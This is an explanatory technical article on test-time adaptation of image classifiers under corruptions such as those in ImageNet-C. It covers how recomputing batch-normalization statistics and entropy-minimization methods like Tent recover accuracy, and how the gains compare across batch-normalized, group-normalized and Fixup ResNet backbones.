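# Does test-time adaptation help because batch-normalized ResNets are fragile? Gains on corrupted images across network backbones

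## What is test-time adaptation, and how is its gain measured?

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained model during deployment, using only the unlabeled test inputs it receives. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, networks that take a photograph and return a label such as "toucan". Ordinarily, a classifier is trained before deployment, when an optimization algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its predictions match the labels on a large collection of example images. The weights then stay fixed while the network makes predictions.

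Networks built this way often do badly when images differ from the training images, for example because of fog or sensor noise. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026), a study of adaptation under time limits, gives the example of a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network. It labels 76.1% of ordinary test photographs correctly and about 18% of heavily corrupted ones. Test-time adaptation aims to recover some of the lost accuracy while the network is in use.

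Older ways of adapting a network to a new kind of image need more data than test-time adaptation does. Fine-tuning continues training on labeled examples of the new images. Domain adaptation needs no new labels, but it trains on the original labeled data (the source data) together with unlabeled images from the new setting (the target data). Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, which set out the strict version of test-time adaptation, point out that source data often can't be used. The model's owner may withhold it for privacy or profit, and reprocessing it may take too much computation. Their version uses only the trained network and the unlabeled target images, and it leaves the original training unchanged. The last condition excludes test-time training, a related method that also updates the network on test images but requires adding an extra task to the original training,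 such as predicting how far an image has been rotated.

The backbone is the pretrained network that a method adapts, including both its architecture and its trained weights. A checkpoint is one specific set of weights for an architecture. Baseline accuracy is accuracy on the shifted images before adaptation.

### Corrupted images as a test

The best-known results come from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. They applied 15 algorithmic corruptions:

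- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severity levels, so the benchmark holds 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on it. They also made CIFAR-10-C the same way from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. CIFAR-10-C takes much less compute to run than ImageNet-C, and papers often report results on both.

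Their summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the share of images a network gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Then

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Dividing by the error of AlexNet, an older and weaker network, keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The result is multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. SqueezeNet, a compact network, scores 104.4, which is worse than AlexNet. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, with an error of 23.9% on clean images.

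mCE is not a percentage of images, so a drop in mCE doesn't equal a rise in accuracy. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, report both for one adapted ResNet-50. Its mCE falls by 14.5, from 76.7 to 62.2, while its accuracy rises by 11.5 points, from 39.2% to 50.7%.

The 39.2% differs from the 18% above because Schneider and colleagues average over all five severity levels, whereas Sreeram and colleagues use only the most severe, as many later papers do. This choice affects both the baseline and the apparent gain. In the CIFAR-10-C experiments of *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), the benefit of one popular method grew sharply with severity, and every method did worse than no adaptation on a small set of mild corruptions, which testing only at level 5 would miss.

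### Three kinds of normalization

Much of the argument about backbones turns on one component, the normalization layer, which rescales the values passing through a network to keep them in a steady range. In a convolutional network, a layer's output for a batch of images is a four-way array: $N$ images, $C$ channels (each a map of where some learned pattern appears), and $H \times W$ positions in each map. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, write the main kinds of normalization in one form:

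$$\mu_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k\in S_i}x_k,\qquad \sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k\in S_i}(x_k-\mu_i)^2+\epsilon},\qquad y_i=\gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}+\beta$$

Here $x_i$ is one value in the array, $S_i$ is the set of $m$ values that share its mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each channel has its own learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. The kinds of normalization differ only in $S_i$.

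| Normalization | Which values $S_i$ contains | What it averages over | Typical backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch (BN) | $k_C=i_C$ | one channel, all positions, all images in the batch | standard ResNets and most other convolutional networks |
| Group (GN) | $k_N=i_N$ and $\lfloor k_C/(C/G)\rfloor=\lfloor i_C/(C/G)\rfloor$ | one image, one of $G$ groups of channels, all positions | ResNets retrained with GN, usually with $G=32$ |
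| Layer (LN) | $k_N=i_N$ | one image, all channels, all positions | vision transformers, in a per-token form |

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a vector of $d$ numbers, called a token. Its layer normalization works on one token at a time. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) defines the mean as $\mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j$ and the variance over the same $d$ numbers.

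Batch normalization is the odd one out, because it behaves differently after training. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, wanted a deployed network's output for an image to depend on that image alone, and not on whatever else was in the batch. So at test time the layer uses a mean and variance stored from training, and the whole operation shrinks to a fixed linear formula:

$$y=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}}\,x+\left(\beta-\frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}}\right)$$

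The stored $\mathrm{E}[x]$ and $\mathrm{Var}[x]$ in this formula don't depend on the test images, so they are wrong if a corruption shifts the values of $x$. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) stresses that its method performs the same computation in training and testing, and the same is true of group normalization (GN). On clean images, a ResNet-50 performs about equally well with batch normalization (BN) or GN. Wu and He measured 23.6% error with BN and 24.1% with GN.

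### The common methods

The simplest method, BN statistics adaptation, replaces the stored means and variances with ones computed from the test images. This returns the shifted values to the range that later layers were trained on. The method needs no gradient step, but it cannot be applied to GN or LN networks because they store no statistics. Other names for it include AdaBN, PredBN and test-time normalization.

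Tent adds learning. It makes the same replacement in a BN network and then adjusts the scales and shifts of the normalization layers to make the predictions more confident. Its objective is to minimize the entropy of the predicted class probabilities $p(\hat y_c)$, averaged over the batch:

$$\min_{\gamma,\beta}\;H(\hat y)=-\sum_c p(\hat y_c)\log p(\hat y_c)$$

Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when every class is equally likely. Computing it requires no labels, and Wang and colleagues chose it because confident predictions tend to be correct more often. For a single image, minimizing entropy has a useless solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most likely. Tent tries to prevent this by optimizing over a whole batch at once and updating only shared parameters that make up less than 1% of the network. This can fail, and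 in the extreme case the model collapses and predicts one or a few classes for every input.

Entropy minimization has since become the dominant choice, according to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), and most other standard methods include some form of it.

| Method | In a phrase | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| BN statistics adaptation | recompute means and variances on test images | stored statistics only |
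| Tent | make predictions more confident | scales and shifts of normalization layers |
| SHOT | confident predictions, spread across many classes, often with labels guessed by clustering | the feature extractor, leaving the final classifier alone |
| EATA | Tent on reliable, non-redundant images, with a penalty for drifting from the original weights | scales and shifts |
| SAR | Tent on reliable images, steering toward solutions that tolerate small weight changes | scales and shifts |
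| MEMO | make many altered copies of one image and sharpen their average prediction | all weights |

Tent, EATA and SAR can all run on a vision transformer. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) did this by updating the scales and shifts of the LN layers instead of the BN layers.

### Online, episodic and offline

A method's score also depends on how long its updates last. In online adaptation, the test images arrive in batches, the model must predict on each batch as it arrives, and updates carry over from one batch to the next. In episodic adaptation, the model returns to its original weights after every batch, so one batch doesn't affect predictions on another. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) also includes a third setting, offline adaptation,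 in which the model adapts to the entire test set, often in several passes, before it predicts anything. This setting is easier. Wang and colleagues report 44.0% error on ImageNet-C for online Tent and 42.3% for offline.

Papers do not use "episodic" and "online" consistently. Sreeram and colleagues call their evaluation episodic, but they reset the model only between corruptions. Within each of the fifteen corruptions, the updates build up over 781 batches of 64 images, so this is online adaptation by the definitions above.

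### Three ways to state a gain

Suppose a model has baseline accuracy $a_0$, reaches $a_1$ after adaptation, and scores $a_{\text{clean}}$ on undamaged images. There are at least three reasonable ways to say how much adaptation helped:

- **Accuracy points:** $a_1-a_0$.
- **Relative error reduction:** $(a_1-a_0)/(1-a_0)$, the fraction by which the number of mistakes falls.
- **Share of the gap closed:** $(a_1-a_0)/(a_{\text{clean}}-a_0)$, the fraction of the accuracy lost to corruption that adaptation recovers.

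The numerator never changes, but the ranking can. Take two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76% | 84% |
| Before adaptation | 20% | 60% |
| After adaptation | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy points | **20** | 10 |
| Relative error reduction | 25% | 25% |
| Share of the gap closed | 36% | **42%** |

With adaptation, model A gains twice as many percentage points of accuracy as model B. Both models make a quarter fewer errors, and model B recovers a larger share of the accuracy it lost to corruption.

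Accuracy points almost automatically favor weak models, which have more lost accuracy to recover. Model A could gain 56 points before it reached its clean accuracy, and model B only 24. Relative error reduction partly corrects for this, but it also counts the mistakes a model would make on clean images, which repairing the corruption should not be expected to fix. The share of the gap excludes those mistakes. (Hendrycks and Dietterich had a similar concern about mCE and proposed relative mCE, which subtracts clean error first.) But when a robust model loses only a few points to corruption, the share of the gap is unstable because its denominator is tiny. It also requires the clean accuracy of the exact checkpoint.

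Wang and colleagues describe Tent as an 18% relative improvement over BN statistics adaptation, but the errors they report, 49.9% for BN adaptation and 44.0% for Tent, imply about 12%, or 15% with the offline figure.

### The usual test model

The *Tent* paper used a batch-normalized ResNet-50 for its ImageNet experiments. Schneider and colleagues tried 25 architectures but used the ResNet-50 for their headline result. Three years later, Yu and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 for their main ImageNet-C comparison, with a baseline accuracy of 18.16% at severity 5. The ResNet-50 in *Tempora*, published in 2026, has the same mean baseline. Sreeram and colleagues call ImageNet-C with this network the "canonical" setting and say they kept it so that others could compare results directly. Their vision transformer results are in an appendix. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (October 2026) also reports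 ImageNet-C results on a ResNet-50, but with group normalization.

Keeping one test model is sensible for ranking methods, but much less useful for finding out how much adaptation helps in general. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) blames "outdated backbones" for part of the confusion in the field and asks whether test-time adaptation might become "a false proposition" once the backbone changes.

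In *Tempora*, how much smaller the gain is on a vision transformer than on a ResNet-50 depends on the method and the measure. The transformer, a ViT-B/16, has 55.53% accuracy before adaptation, three times the ResNet-50's. CMF, the method with the best average on the ResNet-50, adds 31.0 points there and less than half as many, 13.5, on the transformer, but it removes fairly similar shares of the errors, 38% and 30%. Tent's gain is much smaller on the transformer by either measure. It adds 24.7 points on the ResNet-50 and 4.5 on the transformer, and removes 30% and 10% of the errors.

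The gain could come from the method itself or depend on this backbone. If it comes from the method, other networks should recover a similar share of the accuracy they lose to corruption, even where the gain in points is smaller. If it depends on the backbone, that share should also shrink in networks that have no stored statistics to go wrong, or that learned to handle corruption before adaptation.

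## Why does adaptation help a batch-normalized ResNet-50 so much?

Most of the benefit comes from replacing the means and variances that the network stored during training. Each BN layer in a ResNet-50 stores one of each per channel, and they don't match the activations that corrupted images produce. A few dozen unlabeled test images are enough to estimate better values. The parameter updates learned by methods such as Tent usually add less, and on a BN network they tend to fail if the old statistics stay in place.

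### How a corruption upsets the stored statistics

Suppose the activations in one channel of a BN layer, the values passing through it, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training images. One patch of a photograph gives an activation of 2, a strong response. Ignoring the learned scale and shift for now, the layer subtracts the mean of 0, divides by the standard deviation of 1 and passes on 2.

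Now suppose a corruption turns every activation $x$ in this channel into $0.3x+0.5$. The activation of 2 becomes $0.3\times 2+0.5=1.1$. Across the corrupted images the channel's mean is now 0.5 and its standard deviation 0.3. The two sets of statistics give different results:

$$\text{stored: }\frac{1.1-0}{1}=1.1\qquad\qquad\text{recomputed: }\frac{1.1-0.5}{0.3}=2$$

With the stored statistics, a strong response reaches the next layer as a moderate one. The recomputed statistics restore it exactly.

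Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, give the general form of this best case:

$$x'_{ip}=a\,x_{ip}+b$$

Here $x_{ip}$ is the channel's activation for image $i$ at position $p$, and $x'_{ip}$ is its value after the corruption. If $a$ is positive, and $a$ and $b$ are the same for every image and position, normalizing with new statistics undoes the change completely, even if the corruption is unknown.

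Real corruptions change pixels, so they may not simply shift and rescale a deep channel's outputs. Burns and Steinhardt explain why their effect might be close to that. A convolutional filter responds most strongly to one pattern, and if that pattern becomes more common in every image, the channel's mean rises. In their example, every picture becomes greener, and the network uses green as evidence of a frog. A moderate amount of green should then no longer count as evidence, and subtracting the new mean cancels it out. Blur weakens edges, so an edge filter's outputs move toward zero and their variance falls. Dividing by the new, smaller standard deviation amplifies the remaining signal.

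An uncorrected error then spreads. Most BN layers in a ResNet feed a rectifier, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the toy channel has a learned scale of 1 and a learned shift of −1.5. The correct value of 2 becomes 0.5 and passes through the rectifier unchanged. The incorrect value of 1.1 becomes −0.4, which the rectifier turns into 0, so the next convolution receives no sign of the pattern. Its outputs are then wrong too, and they enter another of the 53 BN layers in a ResNet-50, where the stored statistics don't fit them.

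Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, observed this drift in a small ResNet on CIFAR-10-C. Corrupted images pushed activations outside the range produced in training. The further the last hidden layer's activations moved from their training distribution, the worse the predicted probabilities became. Recomputing the statistics brought the activations most of the way back. When Nado and colleagues recomputed the statistics in only the last BN layer, the network did noticeably worse than with no adaptation. A single correction at the end couldn't repair the errors that earlier layers had introduced.

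Schneider and colleagues measured how far the statistics of corrupted images in the ResNet-50 lay from the stored ones, using the Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. The gap was widest in some early and late layers that shrink the activation maps. Within one family of corruptions, the network's error rose almost linearly with the average gap. Predictions for the three noise corruptions, from a line fitted to speckle noise, which is not one of the 15 test corruptions, were off by about 6 percentage points on average. Similar predictions for blur and weather were off by about 11 points.

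### How much the new statistics recover

That correlation could have another explanation, since severe corruptions also destroy information. A more direct test is to replace only the statistics. Schneider and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 from torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained vision models. Its mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2 and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The network's clean accuracy is 76.1%, so the new statistics recovered about 31% of the accuracy lost to corruption. This is a lot for a method that trains nothing, but most of the loss remained.

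The gain varied by type of corruption:

| Corruption family | Error before | Error after | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.3% | 58.4% | 14.9 |
| Digital | 54.4% | 41.5% | 12.8 |
| Weather | 53.9% | 43.8% | 10.0 |
| Blur | 64.9% | 55.7% | 9.2 |

Schneider and colleagues conclude that many of the features the network relies on are still present in corrupted images. If the corruptions had erased them, rescaling could not have restored the accuracy. Adaptation may help least with blur because blur erases fine detail, and rescaling can't recreate missing edges, though it can strengthen faint ones.

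Schneider and colleagues tried the same replacement on 25 torchvision architectures, including DenseNets, VGGs and small networks designed for phones, all of which use batch normalization. It improved every one, usually by around 10 points of mCE.

The ResNet-50 gains more than most networks, with a drop of 14.5 points. The deeper ResNet-101 went from 69.0 to 59.1, and the ResNet-152 from 69.3 to 58.0. The ResNet-50 was 7.7 points behind the ResNet-101 before adaptation and 3.1 points behind afterwards, so even within one family of BN networks, part of its gain is catching up from a weaker start. Schneider and colleagues also found smaller gains for most ResNets trained to resist corruption, and almost none for ResNeXt networks pretrained on billions of Instagram images.

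### How many images it takes

A mean and variance computed from very few images are unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore blend them with the stored values:

$$w=\frac{N}{N+n},\qquad \bar{\mu}=w\,\mu_s+(1-w)\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar{\sigma}^2=w\,\sigma_s^2+(1-w)\,\sigma_t^2$$

The stored training statistics, marked $s$, get weight $w$, and the test-batch statistics, marked $t$, get the remaining weight. The batch holds $n$ images, and the pseudo-sample size $N$ gives the stored statistics as much weight as $N$ extra images would have. With $N=0$, the layer uses only the test-batch statistics. As $N$ grows without limit, the layer approaches its ordinary, unadapted behavior.

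Choosing $N$ means trading one error for another. If we treat a channel's values as independent draws, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

$$\left(\frac{N}{N+n}\right)^2(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2+\frac{n}{(N+n)^2}\,\sigma_t^2$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are now the true test values. The first term is the error from holding on to outdated statistics, and it grows with $N$. The second is sampling noise, and it shrinks.

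Blending can also leave much of a corruption's effect uncorrected. In the toy channel, equal weights give a mean of 0.25 and a variance of $(1+0.09)/2=0.545$. The larger variance makes up most of that average, so the activation of 1.1 is normalized to 1.15 when it should be 2.

For the ResNet-50, whose unadapted mCE is 76.7, the results were:

| Test images $n$ | mCE with $N=1$ | mCE with $N=16$ | mCE with $N=64$ |
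|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.2 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.1 |

Adapting to a single image improves accuracy if the stored statistics keep most of the weight, and severely reduces it if they don't. Eight images with a well-chosen $N$ gave 48.6% accuracy, a gain of 9.4 points, compared with 11.5 points from all 50,000 images. With 32 images, the gain was essentially as large as with all 50,000. Without blending in the stored statistics, it took about eight images to beat the unadapted network.

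In concurrent work, Nado and colleagues reached an mCE of 60.28 with a ResNet-50 by recomputing the statistics on every batch of 100 images. Larger batches improved this only slightly. When they instead reused the statistics from the first batch of each corruption and severity for all later batches, accuracy and calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) dropped very little. The network therefore needs statistics from the right kind of image, but not necessarily from the images it is currently labeling. Schneider and colleagues similarly found that a running average nearly matched full adaptation, even when the images arrived one at a time.

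### Statistics and learned parameters

Tent recomputes the statistics and then learns new scales and shifts, so its published gains combine two effects. Wang and colleagues report results for each stage, so the two effects can be roughly separated. They don't state the unadapted error on ImageNet-C, so the last row of this table uses the 60.8% that Schneider and colleagues measured on another ResNet-50 checkpoint.

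| Benchmark | No adaptation | New statistics | Tent | Share of gain from statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100-C, severity 5 | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% | 82% |
| ImageNet-C, all severities | 60.8% | 49.9% | 44.0% | about 65% |

(The percentages in the middle columns are error rates. CIFAR-100-C is a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C.)

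So the new statistics account for most of the gain on corrupted images, though the learned part is still substantial on ImageNet-C. On other kinds of shift, learning can contribute more than the statistics. Wang and colleagues took a network trained on photographs of house numbers and tested it on handwritten digits. New statistics cut the error from 18.2% to 15.7%, and learning cut it further to 10.0%. On a version of the handwritten digits with colored backgrounds, new statistics left the error unchanged, while learning reduced it by 2.7 points.

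These percentages are calculated by measuring the gain from the new statistics first and attributing the rest to learning. A fairer test would also run the learning without the new statistics. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, as a preliminary check for a study of attacks. They kept the training statistics in ResNets and let Tent and similar methods update only the scales and shifts. At severity 3, none of the methods produced any gain on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C or ImageNet-C. With statistics from the test batch, the same methods gained more than 5, 10 and 12 points on the three benchmarks, respectively.

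This result is odd at first sight, because the scale and shift could in principle do the whole repair themselves. A layer that keeps its stored statistics gives exactly the same output as one with new statistics if its scale and shift change to

$$\gamma'=\gamma\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t},\qquad \beta'=\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\mu_s-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

In the toy channel, starting from a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, this means a scale of 3.33 and a shift of −1.67, which gives $3.33\times1.1-1.67\approx2$. Tent probably has trouble reaching these values because it takes small steps and the scale has to more than triple. The steps also follow the network's own predictions, which are often wrong while the old statistics are in place, so becoming more confident can reinforce mistakes. Recomputing the statistics reaches the right setting in one step without using predictions.

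Wu and colleagues didn't retune the learning rate for the stored statistics, so a more careful method might still work with them. Wang and colleagues got a milder result in the equivalent test. Tent made more errors without new statistics, and could do worse than using new statistics alone.

When learning does work, it seems to do something different from updating the statistics. Wang and colleagues compared a network's internal features on noisy images with its features on the clean originals. New statistics moved the noisy features closer to the clean ones, while Tent moved them further away and closer to the features of a network trained on the correct labels of the noisy images. This means that learning does more than further repair bad statistics, which gives some reason to expect that it could help networks that store no statistics.

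A more recent comparison found that learning added almost nothing. In *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) first added new statistics to a network and then added SAR's learned updates. They report gains of 5 to 20 points from the statistics and between −0.5 and 1 point from SAR. However, their ImageNet-C results differ from other published results. Before adaptation, their ResNet-50 is about 26% accurate at severity 5, compared with 18% for the usual checkpoint. When the corruptions arrive separately, it reaches only 28.0% with new statistics and 28.3% with Tent, whereas in *Tempora*, Tent took the usual checkpoint to about 43%. Jiang and colleagues also gave every method the same learning rate, less than half the rate Wang and colleagues used on ImageNet at the same batch size. Their study supports the view that statistics matter most, but it is weak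 evidence that learning adds nothing.

### Batches that mix corruptions

A BN layer applies one mean and one variance to a whole batch, so it can undo only one stretch and shift at a time. Suppose half the images in the toy batch have the corruption from before, $0.3x+0.5$, and the other half have a second one, $0.3x-0.5$. An original activation of 2 becomes 1.1 in the first half and 0.1 in the second. The mean of the mixed batch is 0. Its variance is $0.09+0.25=0.34$, where 0.09 is the spread within each half and 0.25 comes from the distance between them, so the standard deviation is about 0.58. Then

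$$\frac{1.1-0}{0.58}\approx1.9\qquad\qquad\frac{0.1-0}{0.58}\approx0.17$$

Both values should be 2, but only the first is nearly right, and the second is close to 0. The new mean equals the stored one, so it corrects neither shift, and the new standard deviation mostly reflects the difference between the corruptions. Within this batch, an original activation of −1 under the first corruption comes out higher than an original activation of 2 under the second.

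Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C so that each batch mixed corruptions and severities. Recomputing the batch-normalization statistics on these batches reduced the ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, compared with a reduction of 11.5 points when corruptions and severities were kept separate. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on the images in a batch sharing a corruption.

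ImageNet-C normally guarantees this, because it supplies 50,000 images in a row with one corruption at one severity. Some real uses are similar, such as two that Schneider and colleagues mention, a car driving through a sandstorm and a factory camera with dirt on its lens. A service that receives photographs from thousands of phones is different, because each photograph may have a different corruption.

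Mixing corruptions within a batch can also make adaptation harmful. Jiang and colleagues built batches of 64 images containing all 15 corruptions at severity 5. On ImageNet-C, new batch-normalization statistics cut their ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.6% to 18.7%, and Tent and SAR, which use the same kind of statistics, did no better. On the two CIFAR benchmarks, however, new statistics still raised accuracy by about 4 points under the same mixing.

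Their remedy gives some support to the toy explanation. At each layer, it groups images with similar activations, computes separate statistics for each group, and blends these with the stored ones. On the mixed ImageNet-C batches it reached 29.2%, above the unadapted network. The blending may explain part of the gain, since the stored statistics kept 80% of the weight. Blending batch-wide statistics with the stored ones, without grouping, reached 21.9%.

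Nado and colleagues were more positive about mixed batches. When they combined up to 19 corruption types in batches of 500, new statistics still gave better calibration than the stored ones. This doesn't conflict with the shuffled result from Schneider and colleagues, which concerns accuracy, because calibration can improve even when accuracy doesn't.

### Other ways the repair can fail

The same assumption, that one stretch and shift fits every image and position, can fail even when there is only one corruption or none. Burns and Steinhardt worked through three cases.

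Recentering a feature can cause errors when the mix of classes changes. In a simple example, one feature averages −2 for one class and +2 for another, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and a classifier splits them at 0. If the classes are equally common, the overall mean is 0. If the first class makes up seven-eighths of the test images, the mean drops to −1.5, even though the images within each class are unchanged. Moving the mean back to 0 shifts the first class's average from −2 to −0.5 and raises the share of its images on the wrong side of the split from about 2% to 31%.

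When Burns and Steinhardt recomputed the BN statistics on CIFAR-10-C using fewer and fewer classes, accuracy fell below 50% once only one class was left. Keeping the stored statistics in the last 16 of the network's 37 BN layers prevented most of this loss. Early layers respond to colors and edges, which most classes share, while late layers respond to the classes themselves.

They blacked out the edges of every image, leaving only the central quarter of its area visible. The black pixels changed each channel's mean and variance, so the batch normalization layer rescaled the intact center. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

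**Differences between training and test preparation.** Recomputing the statistics slightly reduces accuracy even on ordinary test images, from 94.8% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10. The network was trained on randomly cropped images, some with blank strips along the edge, so its stored statistics include strips that test images don't have. This difference does no harm unless a layer corrects for it. When Burns and Steinhardt cropped the test images in the same random way while computing the statistics, accuracy returned to 94.8%.

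How much the statistics help also depends on the type of shift. These are accuracies for the torchvision ResNet-50:

| Test images | Stored statistics | New statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| Stylized ImageNet (altered textures and styles) | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| ImageNet (ordinary test photographs) | 76.1% | 75.6% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, collected in the same way) | 63.2% | 60.9% |

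The network's accuracy is 13 points lower on ImageNetV2, but the photographs have much the same textures, contrast and sharpness as the originals. The stored statistics still fit, so there is no mismatch for new ones to correct. Random cropping made up for the loss from adaptation here too, but accuracy reached only 63.8%, barely above the unadapted network. Nado and colleagues saw a similar drop from adaptation on ImageNetV2 with their ResNet-50, from 62.0% to 58.3%.

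Burns and Steinhardt connect this pattern to earlier evidence that ImageNet classifiers depend heavily on texture. If most channels respond to texture and style, new channel statistics can correct mainly changes in texture and style. They note that researchers had already used BN statistics for style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. Results from Schneider and colleagues fit this account. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, new statistics reduced the ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 59.9%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong, its error stayed above 99%.

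## Does the gain survive without batch normalization?

A network without batch normalization (BN) stores no means or variances that a corruption could make outdated. Yet ResNets trained without BN do only slightly better on corrupted images than unadapted BN ResNets of similar clean accuracy. If outdated statistics were the only problem, they would do about as well as BN ResNets do after adaptation. ResNets without BN and vision transformers can both still improve during deployment if a method updates their parameters. In the main benchmark that compares all three kinds of network on ImageNet-C, the best method gains about half as many points on a group-normalized ResNet-50 as on a batch-normalized one, and it gains the most on a transformer.

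These results come mainly from the ordinary test stream, which supplies one corruption at a time with the classes shuffled.

### ResNets trained without batch normalization

Schneider and colleagues compared BN ResNets of three depths with versions without BN. One set used group normalization (GN), and the other used Fixup, a way of choosing initial weights that allows a ResNet to be trained without normalization layers. They trained the GN and Fixup networks for 100 passes through ImageNet with the same settings, and took the BN networks from torchvision. The table shows mCE, where lower is better.

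| Network | BN | GN | Fixup | BN with new statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 67.6 | 58.0 |

Replacing BN with GN lowers the ResNet-50's mCE by 4.3, and replacing it with Fixup lowers it by 4.7, while keeping BN and recomputing its statistics lowers it by 14.5. Training without BN therefore gives only about 30% of the improvement from recomputing the statistics. This share is 14% with GN and 8% with Fixup for the ResNet-101, and 35% and 15% for the ResNet-152.

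This is a reasonably fair comparison of the networks before adaptation, because the architecture is otherwise the same and the error on clean images is similar, at 24.2% for the Fixup ResNet-50 and 23.9% for the BN one. It doesn't show whether the GN and Fixup networks would gain from adaptation, since BN statistics adaptation can't run on them and Schneider and colleagues didn't try learned updates.

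Schneider and colleagues conclude that BN isn't the reason networks are vulnerable to corruption. They think corruption also shifts activations in networks without BN, but that the shift is harder to fix there because it is "absorbed by the model parameters". Adaptation can overwrite the statistics stored in a BN layer, but a GN network stores none, so correcting for corruption means changing its weights, which are fitted to clean activations. The researchers inferred this explanation from the accuracy results, so it is plausible rather than demonstrated.

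It may seem odd that GN doesn't undo a corruption by itself, since it computes a new mean and variance for every test image. One likely reason is that it shares them among several channels. Take a group of two channels, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a clean image. A corruption turns every activation $x$ in the first channel into $0.3x+0.5$, as in the earlier toy example, and leaves the second channel alone. The group's mean is now 0.25, and its variance is

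$$\frac{(0.09+0.25)+1}{2}-0.25^2\approx0.61$$

which gives a standard deviation of about 0.78. An original activation of 2 in the first channel has become 1.1, and GN turns it into

$$\frac{1.1-0.25}{0.78}\approx1.09$$

The correct value is 2, and a BN layer with its old statistics would have passed on 1.1, so GN has not corrected the error. It has also changed the undamaged channel, where an activation of 2 becomes about 2.2. If the corruption had changed both channels in the same way, GN would have restored both. A ResNet-50 with 32 groups has between 2 and 64 channels per group, and a transformer's layer normalization shares one mean and variance among all the channels of a token. Both methods can remove a change common to the channels they normalize together, but not one that affects those channels differently.

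The repair could still be learned, because GN has a separate scale and shift for each channel. In this example, a scale of about 2.6 and a shift of about −0.83 would restore the first channel exactly. Tent and SAR update these parameters, but finding the right values without labels is difficult.

Schneider and colleagues also ran the ResNet-50s on images that suit BN adaptation less well. These are error rates:

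| Test images | BN | BN with new statistics | GN | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, corruptions and severities shuffled together | 61.1% | 60.9% | 57.3% | 56.8% |
| ObjectNet (objects at unusual angles, on unusual backgrounds) | 78.2% | 76.0% | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 63.8% | 59.9% | 61.2% | 65.0% |

Mixing the corruptions reverses the earlier order, because new statistics no longer help, while GN and Fixup keep their small lead. The ObjectNet result is harder to explain, because GN is 7.4 points better than BN there, but new statistics improve the BN network by only 2.2 points. Training with GN must have changed something besides the stored statistics, perhaps the features the network learned. If the same is true on ImageNet-C, outdated statistics explain even less of the gap between GN and BN than the mCE scores suggest.

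### Learned updates on three backbones

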